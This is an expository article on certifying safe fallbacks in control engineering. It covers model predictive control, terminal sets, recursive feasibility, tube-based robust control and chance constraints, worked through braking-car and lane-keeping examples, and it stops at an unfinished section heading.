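# Certifying that a fallback exists when the world model may be wrong

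## What it means to certify a fallback

In control engineering, a fallback is a way of bringing a system from its present state to one where it can safely stay. A certificate is a checkable proof that a fallback exists, given stated assumptions about the world. Engineers write such proofs for cars, robots and chemical plants. Anyone who has to approve an AI system's plans faces a harder version of the same problem.

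A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) detects a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. Its fallback is to brake. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. That is 25 m if the brakes deliver 8 m/s², 40 m if they deliver 5 m/s², and 100 m on ice, where they might deliver 2 m/s².

An engineer who assumes a deceleration between 5 and 8 m/s² can prove in one line of algebra that the car stops with at least 10 m to spare. The proof is correct, but it is useless on ice, where the deceleration is below the assumed range and the car reaches the obstacle still doing 14 m/s.

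These figures are close to those regulators use. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, sets the minimum distance at which a car's sensors must reliably recognise a target at 50 m for a top speed of 70 km/h and 60 m for 80 km/h, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s². Interpolating for 72 km/h gives 52 m, which is 12 m more than the braking distance alone and allows about 0.6 seconds of travel before the brakes take effect. The regulation acknowledges that cars cannot achieve this deceleration on slippery roads. The British Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* says that stopping distances at least double in the wet and can be ten times greater on ice or snow. Ten times 25 m is 250 m, which corresponds to a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², so the ice in the example is not especially slippery.

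| Deceleration | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Highest speed from which 50 m is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 28 m/s (102 km/h) |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 22 m/s (80 km/h) |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | 14 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 0.8 m/s² | 250 m | 9 m/s (32 km/h) |

### Planning with a model

The state of a system is the list of quantities that, together with future controls, determines what happens next. For the braking car, position and speed are enough. A constraint is a condition that the states or controls must always meet. For example, the car must stay short of the obstacle, and no plan may require more braking than the brakes can provide. A world model is any description that predicts what follows from an action. Engineers usually write it as *x*⁺ = *f*(*x*, *u*), where *x* is the current state, *u* is the control and *x*⁺ is the next state. For the car, *f* is basic mechanics, but it could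 also be a neural network trained on driving data.

Whether a state is safe depends on the constraints. A car standing still in its lane satisfies a constraint about the obstacle in front, and will go on satisfying it for as long as the brakes hold. Add a constraint about the lorry behind and the same state may no longer qualify. (The drafters of the UN regulation do list the car's own lane among the places where it may come to rest, along with the hard shoulder and the roadside.)

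Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard way of planning under constraints. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) dates the idea to 1963 and its first real success to the chemical plants of the 1970s, where processes were slow enough for the computers of the day. The controller measures the state and searches for the sequence of *N* controls that minimizes an objective function while keeping the predicted states within the constraints. It carries out only the first control, then measures the state and plans again.

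A planner that looks only *N* steps ahead can adopt only acceptable plans and still reach a state from which no acceptable plan exists. Suppose the car's planner looks one second ahead and replans every second. Its first plan, to carry on at 20 m/s, ends 20 m down the road and breaks no constraint. Its second plan, to keep the same speed, ends at 40 m and breaks none either. The obstacle is now 10 m away, but even with the brakes fully on at 8 m/s², the car covers 16 m in the next second, so the planner has no acceptable plan left.

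### The terminal set

The usual fix is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of safe states chosen in advance. For the car, this might be every state in which it has stopped before the obstacle. A plan to continue at 20 m/s for one second does not end in that set, so the planner has to extend the plan to include the stop.

For this to work, the system must be able to remain in the terminal set after arriving. A set *S* is invariant under a controller *κ* if the system never leaves *S* once inside, meaning that *f*(*x*, *κ*(*x*)) lies in *S* for every *x* in *S*. The terminal set must be invariant under some terminal controller that also respects the constraints. For the stationary car, the terminal controller keeps the brakes on. Many authors use the looser term "control invariant" for a set in which each state has at least one control that keeps the system inside. Picking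 such a control at each state gives a controller under which the set is invariant.

The simplest terminal set is a single equilibrium, a state that some constant control holds fixed. It is easy to verify, but the tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that a small terminal set is hard to reach within *N* steps, so fewer starting states have an acceptable plan. The opposite extreme is the largest control-invariant set inside the constraints. A planner that uses it as the terminal set has an acceptable plan from every state in the set. No planner could do better, because a system that starts outside the set must eventually break a constraint.

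The largest invariant set usually can't be computed. Invariant sets are "extremely challenging (if not impossible) to compute" for nonlinear systems, according to *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023), and using equilibria instead can drastically shrink the region from which the controller works. A planner may therefore fail to find a certified plan in a state from which the system could have been saved, which is inconvenient but errs on the side of safety.

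### Why one good plan guarantees the next

With a terminal set, MPC is recursively feasible, meaning that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The proof is short, and most of the later sections describe attempts to make it work when the model is imperfect.

Suppose the system is at state *x*₀ and the planner has found acceptable controls *u*₀, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ that take the model through states *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, with *x*ₙ in the terminal set. The system applies *u*₀ and, because the model is perfect, arrives at exactly *x*₁.

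We first drop *u*₀ from the plan. The remaining controls lead from *x*₁ through the same states as before to *x*ₙ, and those states already met the constraints. The plan is now one step too short, so we append *κ*(*x*ₙ), the control that the terminal controller applies at *x*ₙ. Because the terminal set is invariant under *κ*, the extra state also lies in that set, and the extra control breaks no constraint. So *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁, *κ*(*x*ₙ) is an acceptable plan of the full length. The same argument applies at every later step. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, summarizes the procedure as removing the control already executed, shifting the rest forward, and appending the terminal control.

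Suppose the car has a four-second plan in one-second steps: hold its speed for one second, brake at 8 m/s² for two, then brake at 4 m/s² for the last. The model predicts that the car will be at 20, 36, 44 and 46 m at the end of each step, and stationary at the last. One second later the car is at 20 m, and the shifted plan is to brake at 8, 8 and 4 m/s² and then stand still. The planner may look for something better, such as a gentler stop, but if it finds nothing it can use the shifted plan. It cannot let the car hold its speed for another second, because from 40 m no sequence of controls ends in the terminal set.

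The proof doesn't require the plan to be the best one, so a planner that runs out of computing time can safely use the shifted plan. It does require an acceptable plan at the first step, so it doesn't apply to a car that switches on its planner 10 m from a wall at 20 m/s.

The proof relies on a perfect model in only one step, the claim that the system is now at exactly *x*₁. Grüne calls this setting "nominal", meaning that the mismatch between model and reality is small enough to neglect. On ice it is too large to neglect. When the car begins to brake at 20 m, the model predicts that one second later it will be at 36 m, moving at 12 m/s. If the real deceleration is 2 m/s², it will be at 39 m, moving at 18 m/s. From there, even a planner that still assumes 8 m/s² calculates a stopping distance of 20 m, and only 11 m remain. The shifted plan no longer works, and no other plan can replace it.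 Tube-based control, covered in the next section, makes this step valid for errors up to a stated size.

Sensing can also invalidate the argument, even if the model of the car's motion is perfect. A robot that explores as it moves may have to recompute its terminal set at every step, and the last state of the shifted plan must then lie in the new set as well as the old one. If the car discovers a van where it planned to stop, that state lies outside the new set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, lists two further conditions for recursive feasibility: successive terminal sets must be compatible, and the planner's information updates must match how the real sensors behave.

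### The general form of a certificate

MPC is one way of producing fallbacks, but a fallback can be certified without it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general object, the recoverable set of a controller. This set contains every state from which the controller, running for a time *T*, keeps the system within the constraints throughout and has it in the terminal set at the end. Certifying a fallback from the current state means proving that the state belongs to this set.

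Kim and colleagues define the set for one known model. Replacing that model with a set of possible worlds, *W*, gives the form of certificate that the rest of this discussion relies on:

> For every world *w* in *W*, this controller reaches a safe state from the present state within *T* steps and breaks no constraint on the way.

The time limit matters because nobody could ever show that a promise to reach safety eventually had been broken. The safe state must also be safe in every world in *W*. A stopped car stays put on a dry slope but may start to slide on an icy one, even with its wheels locked. If it does, being stopped was not a safe state in that world.

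A certificate of this kind shows that one manoeuvre would keep the system safe from one starting state. It does not need to show that the controller could rescue the system from every state, so it is far easier to produce than a general safety proof. Because it covers only one state and one manoeuvre, the controller needs a new certificate at every step, or an argument such as recursive feasibility that extends the previous one to the next step.

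To support the statement, someone has to supply the proof, the choice of *W*, and evidence that the real world lies in *W*. The proof is the easiest of these to check because it is mathematics, and a second engineer or a computer can go through it without seeing the car.

It is easy to choose the set *W* without noticing the assumptions involved. The opening example treats only the deceleration as uncertain. It assumes that the brakes respond instantly, the road is level, the obstacle stays where it is, and the distance is exactly 50 m. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 m first, which uses up the entire margin at 5 m/s². Worlds can also differ in what counts as safe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a loss of friction, which changes how the car moves, with a blocked view, which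 does not change the car's motion but rules out states that would be safe if nobody could be hiding behind the obstruction.

Widening *W*, the obvious response, means fewer situations can be certified. If *W* includes a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², no proof exists at 20 m/s and 50 m, because the statement is false. The car would have to be going 14 m/s or less, and including 0.8 m/s² lowers that limit to 9 m/s. A *W* that left nothing out would include a world in which the brakes do nothing, so only a parked car could be certified. Every useful certificate therefore excludes some worlds, and someone has to justify the assumption that the real world is not one of them.

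That justification is the evidence, and it comes from brake tests, weather reports, friction measurements and inspections, not from algebra. The UN regulation requires a testing body, the Technical Service, to check that a car's sensors detect a road user at the distance the manufacturer declared. The manufacturer must also show the Technical Service how the system lowers its top speed to suit the detection range and deceleration it actually has. Without this last requirement, the 5 m/s² deceleration in the regulation's table would rest on an assumption about the weather. Zheng and colleagues review controllers that override a driver or a learned planner that is about to do something dangerous. They conclude that the guarantees are only as reliable as the underlying model. Their example is again an icy road, which neither the planner nor its supervisor had modelled, so the second layer of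 protection did not help.

### One fallback for every world, or one for each

Certifying that "there is a fallback that works in every world in *W*" is a much stronger claim than certifying that "for every world in *W* there is a fallback that works". In logical notation, the first is ∃*π* ∀*w* and the second is ∀*w* ∃*π*, where *π* is the fallback.

The difference doesn't matter for the car and the range from 5 to 8 m/s², because braking hard works throughout that range. It does matter if a deer is in the road 20 m ahead, too close for the car to stop, and is certain to bolt either left or right. Steering right is a good fallback if the deer goes left, and steering left is a good fallback if it goes right, but no single manoeuvre is safe in both cases. A driver who has proved only the weaker claim knows that a good fallback exists, but not which one it is.

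The stronger claim is true again if the controller can tell the worlds apart in time to act, provided that *π* may be a rule for responding to observations and not just a fixed list of actions. If the deer commits to a direction while there is still time to steer, "hold the lane, watch, then steer the other way" is one controller that works in both worlds. The rule may not use information before it arrives, a requirement that Zheng and colleagues call non-anticipativity. Two branches of a plan must prescribe identical controls until the available observations can distinguish them, so the plan has a shared trunk that forks later. If every branch ends in a suitable invariant set, the terminal-set argument can carry over to the whole tree, but only for the futures included as branches.

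Deciding that a branch point has come is itself a judgement. Zheng and colleagues, for example, suggest treating another driver's cut-in as settled once its estimated probability passes 0.95. From then on the planner plans for only one outcome, so its safety depends on how well calibrated that estimate is.

The knowledge also has to come in time. A car that detects the ice only by braking for the obstacle 50 m away has identified its world correctly but too late, because at 20 m/s every available control then leads to a collision. The Highway Code advises drivers in snow or ice to check their grip by braking gently in a safe place, before they need it.

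## Robust and tube-based control: a fallback for every error within a bound

The proof of recursive feasibility breaks down on a real car because the car never arrives at exactly the state that the model predicted. Robust control keeps the model and adds a term for its errors:

> *x*⁺ = *f*(*x*, *u*) + *w*

The disturbance *w* is the difference between the model's predicted next state and the actual one. It can have any cause, such as a gust of wind, a worn tyre or a term the modeller left out. The engineer assumes that every disturbance lies in a set *W*, the error bound, and looks for a fallback that works for any sequence of disturbances from *W*. Each such sequence is one of the possible worlds that the certificate has to cover.

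One state and one control are enough to show how this works. Let *x* be a car's distance in metres to the left of the centre of its lane, *u* the distance that the steering shifts it in one time step, and *w* the push it gets from the wind and the slope of the road:

> *x*⁺ = *x* + *u* + *w*, with |*w*| ≤ 0.1, |*x*| ≤ 1 and |*u*| ≤ 0.5

A planner that ignores *w* can accept a plan to drive at *x* = 1, the edge of the permitted range, perhaps to pass a parked van. A push of 0.1 then puts the car at 1.1 and breaks the constraint.

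The trouble can also arise away from the edge. Suppose a plan predicts the states *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and the first disturbance is *w*₀, so the car arrives at *x*₁ + *w*₀. If it carries out the remaining controls and nothing else disturbs it, it will pass through *x*₂ + *w*₀, *x*₃ + *w*₀ and so on. The planner never checked those states, and the last one, *x*ₙ + *w*₀, may lie outside the terminal set. The appended control *κ*(*x*ₙ) was safe at *x*ₙ, but invariance provides no guarantee for states outside the set.

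Constraints and disturbances together can leave a predictive controller without an acceptable plan. *Systems with persistent disturbances* (Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa, 2001) already called this well known. Ordinary model predictive control (MPC) tolerates some error because it replans from the measured state. But when the constraints on the state are hard, the error it tolerates can be arbitrarily small or zero, as Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019) note in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*. Raković's advice in the lecture slides *Robust Model Predictive Control* (2016) is to "ensure robustness by design rather than hoping to get it for free".

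### Planning against the worst disturbance

Min-max MPC is the most direct way to do that. The planner chooses a sequence of controls, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the disturbances that make the outcome as bad as possible:

> Choose *u*₀, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ to minimize the highest cost that any disturbances *w*₀, …, *w*ₙ₋₁ in *W* can cause, while ensuring that every constraint holds and the final state lies in the terminal set for all such disturbances.

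Any solution is a fallback for every world within the bound. But often no solution exists, because the planner must choose all *N* controls before any disturbance has occurred. In the lane example, uncorrected pushes add up, so after *k* steps the car may be up to 0.1*k* metres from its planned position. After ten steps the possible positions fill the whole permitted range, so no eleven-step plan is acceptable, even from the centre of the lane. Yet a driver who starts at the centre and steers halfway back to it at every step would stay within 0.2 metres of it.

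Such a plan ignores that the real controller will measure the car's position at every step. A longer horizon helps when the model is perfect, but here it makes matters worse. The lecture slides *Minmax MPC* therefore advise against solving for the controls directly, since a min-max problem needs feedback to give reasonable performance.

With feedback, the planner chooses a policy, a sequence of *N* functions that each prescribe a control for every possible state. A driver who watches which way the deer runs before steering is following such a policy. Finding a policy is harder because the planner must search among functions instead of lists of numbers. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004) judged min-max problems with constraints and disturbances to be, in general, too demanding for practical use.

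One exact method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the terminal set and tabulates the best control for every state. With 100 grid values per state variable, the table needs 100 entries for one variable, a million for three, and a trillion for six. Raković calls this growth the curse of dimensionality, the usual term for it.

Another method plans for a finite number of disturbance sequences. For linear systems with convex constraints, it is enough to consider the extreme disturbances. The lane example has two extremes per step, so there are 1,024 sequences over ten steps. With three independent disturbances, there would be eight extremes per step and about a billion sequences. *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (Olucak and Cunis, 2026) says in its survey of methods that sampling some of the sequences gives only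 probabilistic guarantees and still becomes intractable with many samples and long horizons.

### Building the tube

Tube MPC avoids the search by choosing one feedback rule in advance. Mayne, Seron and Raković published the standard version in 2005, and Raković and Mayne (2005) refined it in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*. Both versions apply to linear systems of the form *x*⁺ = *Ax* + *Bu* + *w*.

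The planner works on a nominal copy of the system that has no disturbances, *z*⁺ = *Az* + *Bv*. The path of *z* is the centre line of the tube, and the error *e* = *x* − *z* is the distance of the real system from it. To keep that distance small, the controller adds a correction to each planned control, known as the ancillary feedback:

> *u* = *v* + *K*(*x* − *z*)

Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives *e*⁺ = (*A* + *BK*)*e* + *w*. The planned control *v* cancels, so the error evolves the same way whatever the plan is, and the engineer can bound it once, before the planner runs.

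That bound is a robustly invariant set *R*, meaning that if the error is in *R* now, it will be in *R* at the next step for every disturbance in *W*. In the lane example, with *K* = −0.5, the error obeys *e*⁺ = 0.5*e* + *w*. A band |*e*| ≤ *r* is robustly invariant if 0.5*r* + 0.1 ≤ *r*, so the smallest such band has *r* = 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. With this feedback, the error stays within 20 cm instead of growing without limit.

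| Steps since the error was zero | Largest error without feedback | Largest error with feedback −0.5*e* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.200 |

In higher dimensions a system has many robustly invariant sets, and the smallest lies inside all the others. Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019) approximate this smallest set in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, because a tube larger than necessary leaves less room for planning.

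The planner leaves room for error by tightening its constraints. The nominal state *z* must stay where any error in *R* still leaves *x* within its limits, which in the lane means |*z*| ≤ 0.8. The correction uses up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the steering, so the planned control must satisfy |*v*| ≤ 0.4.

The terminal set must be invariant for the nominal system under these tighter limits. In the lane example, the whole range |*z*| ≤ 0.8 satisfies this with the terminal controller *v* = −0.5*z*, which halves *z* at every step and keeps |*v*| ≤ 0.4. The real car then stays within 0.2 m of a nominal car that stays within 0.8 m of the centre, so |*x*| ≤ 1 indefinitely.

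The planner may also choose where the nominal path starts, as long as the real state lies within *R* of that point. A car at *x* = 1 can use *z*₀ = 0.8, so in this example every permitted position has a certified plan. Raković and Mayne found that the problem solved at each step is only slightly more complex than in ordinary MPC.

Suppose the car has to pass the parked van and the planner now holds the nominal path at 0.8, with *v* = 0. If the car starts on that path and the wind pushes it outwards by the full 0.1 at every step, its positions are 0.9, 0.95, 0.975, 0.9875 and so on. The car approaches the edge at 1 but never crosses it.

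### The proof, and where it uses the bound

Suppose that at state *x* the planner has a nominal path *z*₀, …, *z*ₙ with controls *v*₀, …, *v*ₙ₋₁. The path satisfies the tightened constraints and ends in the terminal set, and *x* − *z*₀ lies in *R*.

1. The controller applies *u* = *v*₀ + *K*(*x* − *z*₀). The tightened limit on *v*₀ left room for the correction, so *u* respects the real limit.
2. The system moves to *x*⁺, and the new error is *x*⁺ − *z*₁ = (*A* + *BK*)(*x* − *z*₀) + *w*. This is algebra and holds for any *w*.
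3. Because *w* lies in *W* and *R* is robustly invariant, the new error lies in *R*. **This line uses the error bound.**
4. The tightened limit on *z*₁ left room for any error in *R*, so *x*⁺ respects the real constraints. **This line uses the error bound, through line 3.**
5. Shift the nominal plan by one step, as in the perfect-model proof. The nominal system has no disturbances, so the shifted path satisfies the tightened constraints and ends in the terminal set.
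6. The shifted path starts at *z*₁, and *x*⁺ − *z*₁ lies in *R*. It is therefore an acceptable plan for *x*⁺. **This line uses the error bound, through line 3.**

Line 3 replaces the claim that the system arrives exactly at the predicted state with the weaker claim that it arrives within *R* of it. The engineer also used the bound earlier to calculate *R* and, from *R*, the tightened limits. A single disturbance outside *W* can invalidate line 3, and lines 4 and 6 with it.

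The fallback this proof certifies is a single rule for responding to errors that works for every disturbance sequence within the bound.

*Systems with persistent disturbances* restricts the constraints by suitable amounts, which can grow along the plan, so the planner doesn't have to subtract the full width of the tube from the first step. If the nominal path starts at the measured state, the error is zero now, at most 0.1 after one step and at most 0.15 after two. The limits on the planned position can therefore be 1, 0.9, 0.85 and so on, falling towards 0.8.

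Recursive feasibility then needs a slightly different argument, which reappears in the newer nonlinear methods. After one step the car is at *z*₁ + *w*₀, and the new plan has to start there. The feedback halves this deviation at every step, so *z*₂ becomes *z*₂ + 0.5*w*₀, a change of at most 0.05. This state was second in the old plan and is first in the new one, so its limit rises from 0.85 to 0.9, which is exactly enough to allow for the largest possible change. The same holds for later states in the plan.

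### What the margin costs

With the same feedback and a bound of *d* instead of 0.1, the tube extends 2*d* on either side and the correction uses up to *d* of the steering. The planner keeps |*z*| ≤ 1 − 2*d* and |*v*| ≤ 0.5 − *d*. At *d* = 0.25 it has lost half of its room and steering. At *d* = 0.5 it has none of either left and can only plan to stay at the centre. Beyond that, no controller can keep the car in the lane, because full steering can't cancel a sustained push of size *d*.

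The choice of feedback also affects the tube's width and the steering needed. With *K* = −1 the car corrects the whole error at once, which narrows the tube to 0.1 and still uses only 0.1 of the steering. It has this advantage over *K* = −0.5 only if the controller measures the position perfectly. If the measurement can be wrong by 5 cm, the tube for *K* = −0.5 widens to 0.25 and the correction takes up to 0.15. With *K* = −1 the tube is only 0.15 wide, but the correction takes up to 0.2 because the controller responds in full to measurement errors.

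Lorenzetti and Pavone handle imperfect measurement in general by stacking two errors, the gap between the real state and its estimate and the gap between the estimate and the nominal path. They then find one robustly invariant set for the pair. The proof is the same, but the engineer has to bound the sensor noise as well as the disturbances. Their nominal system also runs on its own after the start, without resetting to the measured state. This makes the online problem exactly as complex as ordinary MPC, but the planner can't take advantage of helpful disturbances.

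Raković and Mayne chose the feedback by solving a small optimization problem, with weights on how much room the tube takes from the allowed states and how much from the allowed controls. Their test system has a position and a velocity, disturbances of up to 0.5 in each, and controls of up to 2.4. The resulting feedback can use up to 0.88, which leaves 1.52 for the planner, so more than a third of the available control is reserved for disturbances that may not occur.

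### Uncertain parameters

A constant bound on *w* describes many modelling errors poorly. If the car's steering is between 20% weaker and 20% stronger than the model assumes, the error is zero when the car drives straight and grows as it steers harder. A constant bound large enough for the hardest steering would cover this error, but it would make the tube wider than necessary when the car steers less.

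*Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) uses a tube whose size changes along the plan. The model is *x*⁺ = *A*(*θ*)*x* + *B*(*θ*)*u* + *w*, where the parameter *θ* has a fixed but unknown value in a known set. Each cross-section of the tube is a basic shape that the planner can shift and scale. The planner must choose the scaling factors and controls together so that every state in one cross-section moves into the next, for every allowed parameter and disturbance.

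In the lane example with uncertain steering, a half-width *α* at one step requires the next to be at least

> *α*⁺ = 0.6*α* + 0.2|*v*| + 0.1

The factor 0.6 reflects feedback that works less well when the steering is weak, and the middle term is the error in the planned manoeuvre. While the plan is to drive straight, the tube's half-width settles at 0.25. If the planner then shifts the car by 0.3 m in each of two steps, the half-width grows to 0.31 and 0.35, then shrinks to 0.31 and 0.28. A tube of constant size would need a half-width of 0.4 throughout to allow *v* = 0.3. The planner's constraints include the extra width that hard steering causes, so the planner can choose a gentler manoeuvre where room is tight.

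The terminal condition has to hold for every allowed parameter as well. Parsi and colleagues require the last cross-section to be centred on the target and no larger than a chosen size, from which the feedback can keep the system in a cross-section of at most that size. In the lane, any half-width from 0.25 to 1 would do. A single feedback rule must therefore stabilize the system across the whole parameter set, and if the set is too wide, no such rule exists. (The controller can also discard parameter values that its measurements have ruled out, which narrows the tube as it drives.)

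### Nonlinear systems

For nonlinear systems, the planned control no longer cancels out of the error equation, so feedback that keeps a drone close to a slow path may not keep it close to a fast one.

Köhler and colleagues assume there is a feedback that shrinks the distance between the real and nominal systems by at least a fixed factor per step, as long as they start close enough. They measure this distance with a function suited to the system, called an incremental Lyapunov function. The tube's size at each step is then a single number, which the planner computes by multiplying the previous size by the factor and adding the largest disturbance possible near the planned state. Running the planner requires only a few constants that describe the function and the feedback, not the formulas for either.

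The error bound can differ from place to place. In regions where the model is poor, the tube would widen and violate the constraints, so the planner avoids them. The bound must still be correct in those regions, which are presumably where the engineer knows least.

Olucak and Cunis do nearly all of the computation offline. Their method searches for a set of states, described by a polynomial, in which some available control can always keep the system despite the worst allowed disturbance. During operation, the controller solves one small optimization problem for the current control instead of planning over a horizon. If the precomputed functions meet the robust terminal conditions, the system always satisfies its constraints and is input-to-state stable, meaning that it settles near its target, at a distance that depends on the size of the disturbances.

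Olucak and Cunis tested this in simulation on a spacecraft that has to stop tumbling, with disturbing torques of up to a tenth of the available control torque. Over 20 random starts, each control took 0.015 ms to compute on average and 0.064 ms at worst. A tube-based competitor took 6.26 ms on average and 290 ms at worst, which is longer than the 100 ms between control updates. In another 20 simulated runs, each an hour long, the spacecraft had to turn to a new attitude and stayed within its limits every time. However, the proof assumes that the control changes continuously, while the simulated controller held it constant between updates. Olucak and Cunis acknowledge that the spacecraft could leave the safe set between updates, though they never observed this. The precomputed set also applies to only one target state.

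### Choosing the feedback along with the plan

A feedback rule fixed in advance can't suit every manoeuvre. Optimizing the rule together with the plan would give a narrower tube where space is tight, but the obvious formulation is hard to solve. In the lane example, with feedback −*ke*, (1 − *k*)² of a push at the first step remains after two more steps, and (1 − *k*)³ remains after three. These powers make the optimization nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a poor solution or fail to find an acceptable one.

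Disturbance-feedback MPC, also known as system level synthesis, removes the powers by making each control depend on past disturbances instead of past states:

> *u*ₖ = *v*ₖ + *Φ*ₖ,₀*w*₀ + … + *Φ*ₖ,ₖ₋₁*w*ₖ₋₁

The controller can work out each past disturbance by comparing the measured state with the predicted one. If the lane planner responds to *w*₀ with *φ*₁*w*₀ at the first opportunity and *φ*₂*w*₀ at the next, the remaining effect is (1 + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂)*w*₀. This effect is linear in the unknowns *φ*₁ and *φ*₂, so for linear systems the whole problem becomes convex.

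*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems with a full proof of recursive feasibility, which earlier nonlinear versions generally lacked. The controller plans a nominal path with the nonlinear model and approximates the dynamics around that path by a linear system. The error bound must cover the external disturbances and the error of this approximation, which grows with the square of the distance from the path.

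This makes the problem circular, since a wide tube causes large approximation errors, which widen the tube further. If the lane's error equation includes an extra term *μe*², the half-width *r* must satisfy 0.5*r* + 0.1 + *μr*² ≤ *r*. With *μ* = 0.5 the smallest possible half-width is 0.28 instead of 0.2, and above *μ* = 0.625 no half-width works. Leeman and colleagues let the planner choose the tube's radius at each step, provided it is large enough to contain the errors it causes.

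The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The controller measures the state exactly.
- The dynamics are smooth.
- The error bound holds throughout the permitted range.
- A robustly invariant terminal set exists.

If the planner finds an acceptable plan at the start and every disturbance stays within the bound, the planner will find an acceptable plan at every later step and the system will respect its constraints. The proof uses the shifting argument from the lane with growing margins. The old tube already had room for the mismatch after the first step, so the new tube fits inside the old one.

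Leeman and colleagues tested the complete method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, planning ten steps ahead. The predicted tubes stayed within the constraints. However, they obtained the bound on curvature by sampling states, and a sample can miss the state where the curvature is greatest. The generic solver in this test was extremely slow. On a similar problem with 15 steps, another standard solver took 5.4 seconds on average.

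Leeman and colleagues' main demonstration was a simulated rocket landing with 17 state variables. A specialized solver took about 20 ms per step, well within the 50 ms available, and the rocket landed upright without breaking a constraint. A comparison controller that only penalized violations broke safety-critical limits by wide margins. To reach this speed without a custom design for the rocket, they set the curvature term to zero, left out the terminal constraints, and dropped the variables that let a shifted plan absorb the first mismatch. The theorem requires all three omitted components, so the landing doesn't demonstrate the certified method, though it is good evidence that planning with tubes helps in practice.

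Computation time is becoming less of an obstacle. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) runs a related method on a graphics processor. For a horizon of 1,000 steps on a simple car model, its solver took 0.8 seconds, compared with 189 seconds for an earlier one. It computed plans, feedback and tubes in about 20 ms on average for robots with many more state variables than exact reachability methods can handle. Fang and Chou tested it on a physical four-legged robot with 61 state variables, which walked around an obstacle and stayed inside its tube. They also ran it on a simulated humanoid with 75 state variables.

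Fang and Chou also flew a simulated drone past obstacles under disturbances. Ordinary MPC collided in 6 of 31 runs and the robust version in none, and the robust part took only about 3% of the computing time. Their bound doesn't formally include the error of the linear approximation. They note that it could, but the plans would then be more cautious. The evidence that the drone is safe therefore comes partly from the 31 runs. If these were independent trials, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 9%.

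## Chance-constrained control: a fallback with a stated probability

A tube of finite width can contain every possible path only if the disturbances have a maximum size. Gaussian noise, the usual model of random error, has no maximum. If the pushes on the car in the lane example are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, about one in 370 exceeds 0.3 m, and a push of a metre is extraordinarily unlikely but possible.

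Even when the noise has a bound, the bound may be so wide that no plan is acceptable. Ao, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*, tested controllers on three simulated tasks: moving a mass on a spring, landing a rocket and placing a screw in a spine. A robust controller that used the largest noise in a sample as its bound found no acceptable plan for any of the three tasks.

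Chance-constrained control accepts a small probability of failure instead. The certificate then takes this form:

> For every distribution *P* in a set 𝒫, this controller has a probability of at least 1 − *ε* of reaching a safe state from the current state within *T* steps without breaking any constraint on the way.

The set 𝒫 replaces the set of possible worlds. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, we are assuming that we know the noise distribution exactly.

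### Which probability

A chance constraint can cover one moment or a whole plan:

- A per-step constraint requires the car to respect a limit with probability at least 1 − *ε* at each step, considered alone.
- A joint constraint requires it to respect several limits at once, such as those on position and steering, with that probability.
- A whole-plan constraint, also known as "joint in time", requires it to respect every limit at every step with that probability.

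A ten-second manoeuvre at ten steps per second has 100 steps. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Real violations are rarely independent, because a car that has left its lane tends to stay out for a while. Without independence, the total can be anywhere from 1%, if a run with a violation at one step has one at every step, to 100%, if no run ever contains two.

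The chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step, however the violations depend on each other. This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. A planner with a 5% limit for a whole 100-step plan can therefore allow 0.05% at each step, or divide the 5% unevenly and allow more at steps where there is little room.

A fallback needs a guarantee that covers the whole plan, because respecting the limits at steps 8 to 100 doesn't help a car that hit an obstacle at step 7. Most of the guarantees below cover each step separately. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) is an exception. It uses conformal prediction, a way of setting margins from past errors, to satisfy constraints jointly across time steps.

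Limiting how often a constraint is violated on average, instead of guaranteeing it at every step, is sensible for room temperature but not for collisions. *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (Shi and Jones, 2025) describes a controller that limits the share of steps with a violation, much as a European standard lets buildings be outside their comfort range 5% of the time. The controller plans against larger disturbances after a violation and smaller ones otherwise. When the share of violations is close to the limit, it protects the next step against every disturbance in a known worst-case set. This keeps the average within the limit without requiring the disturbance distribution to be known, but someone must still supply the worst-case set.

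### What it is worth to know the distribution

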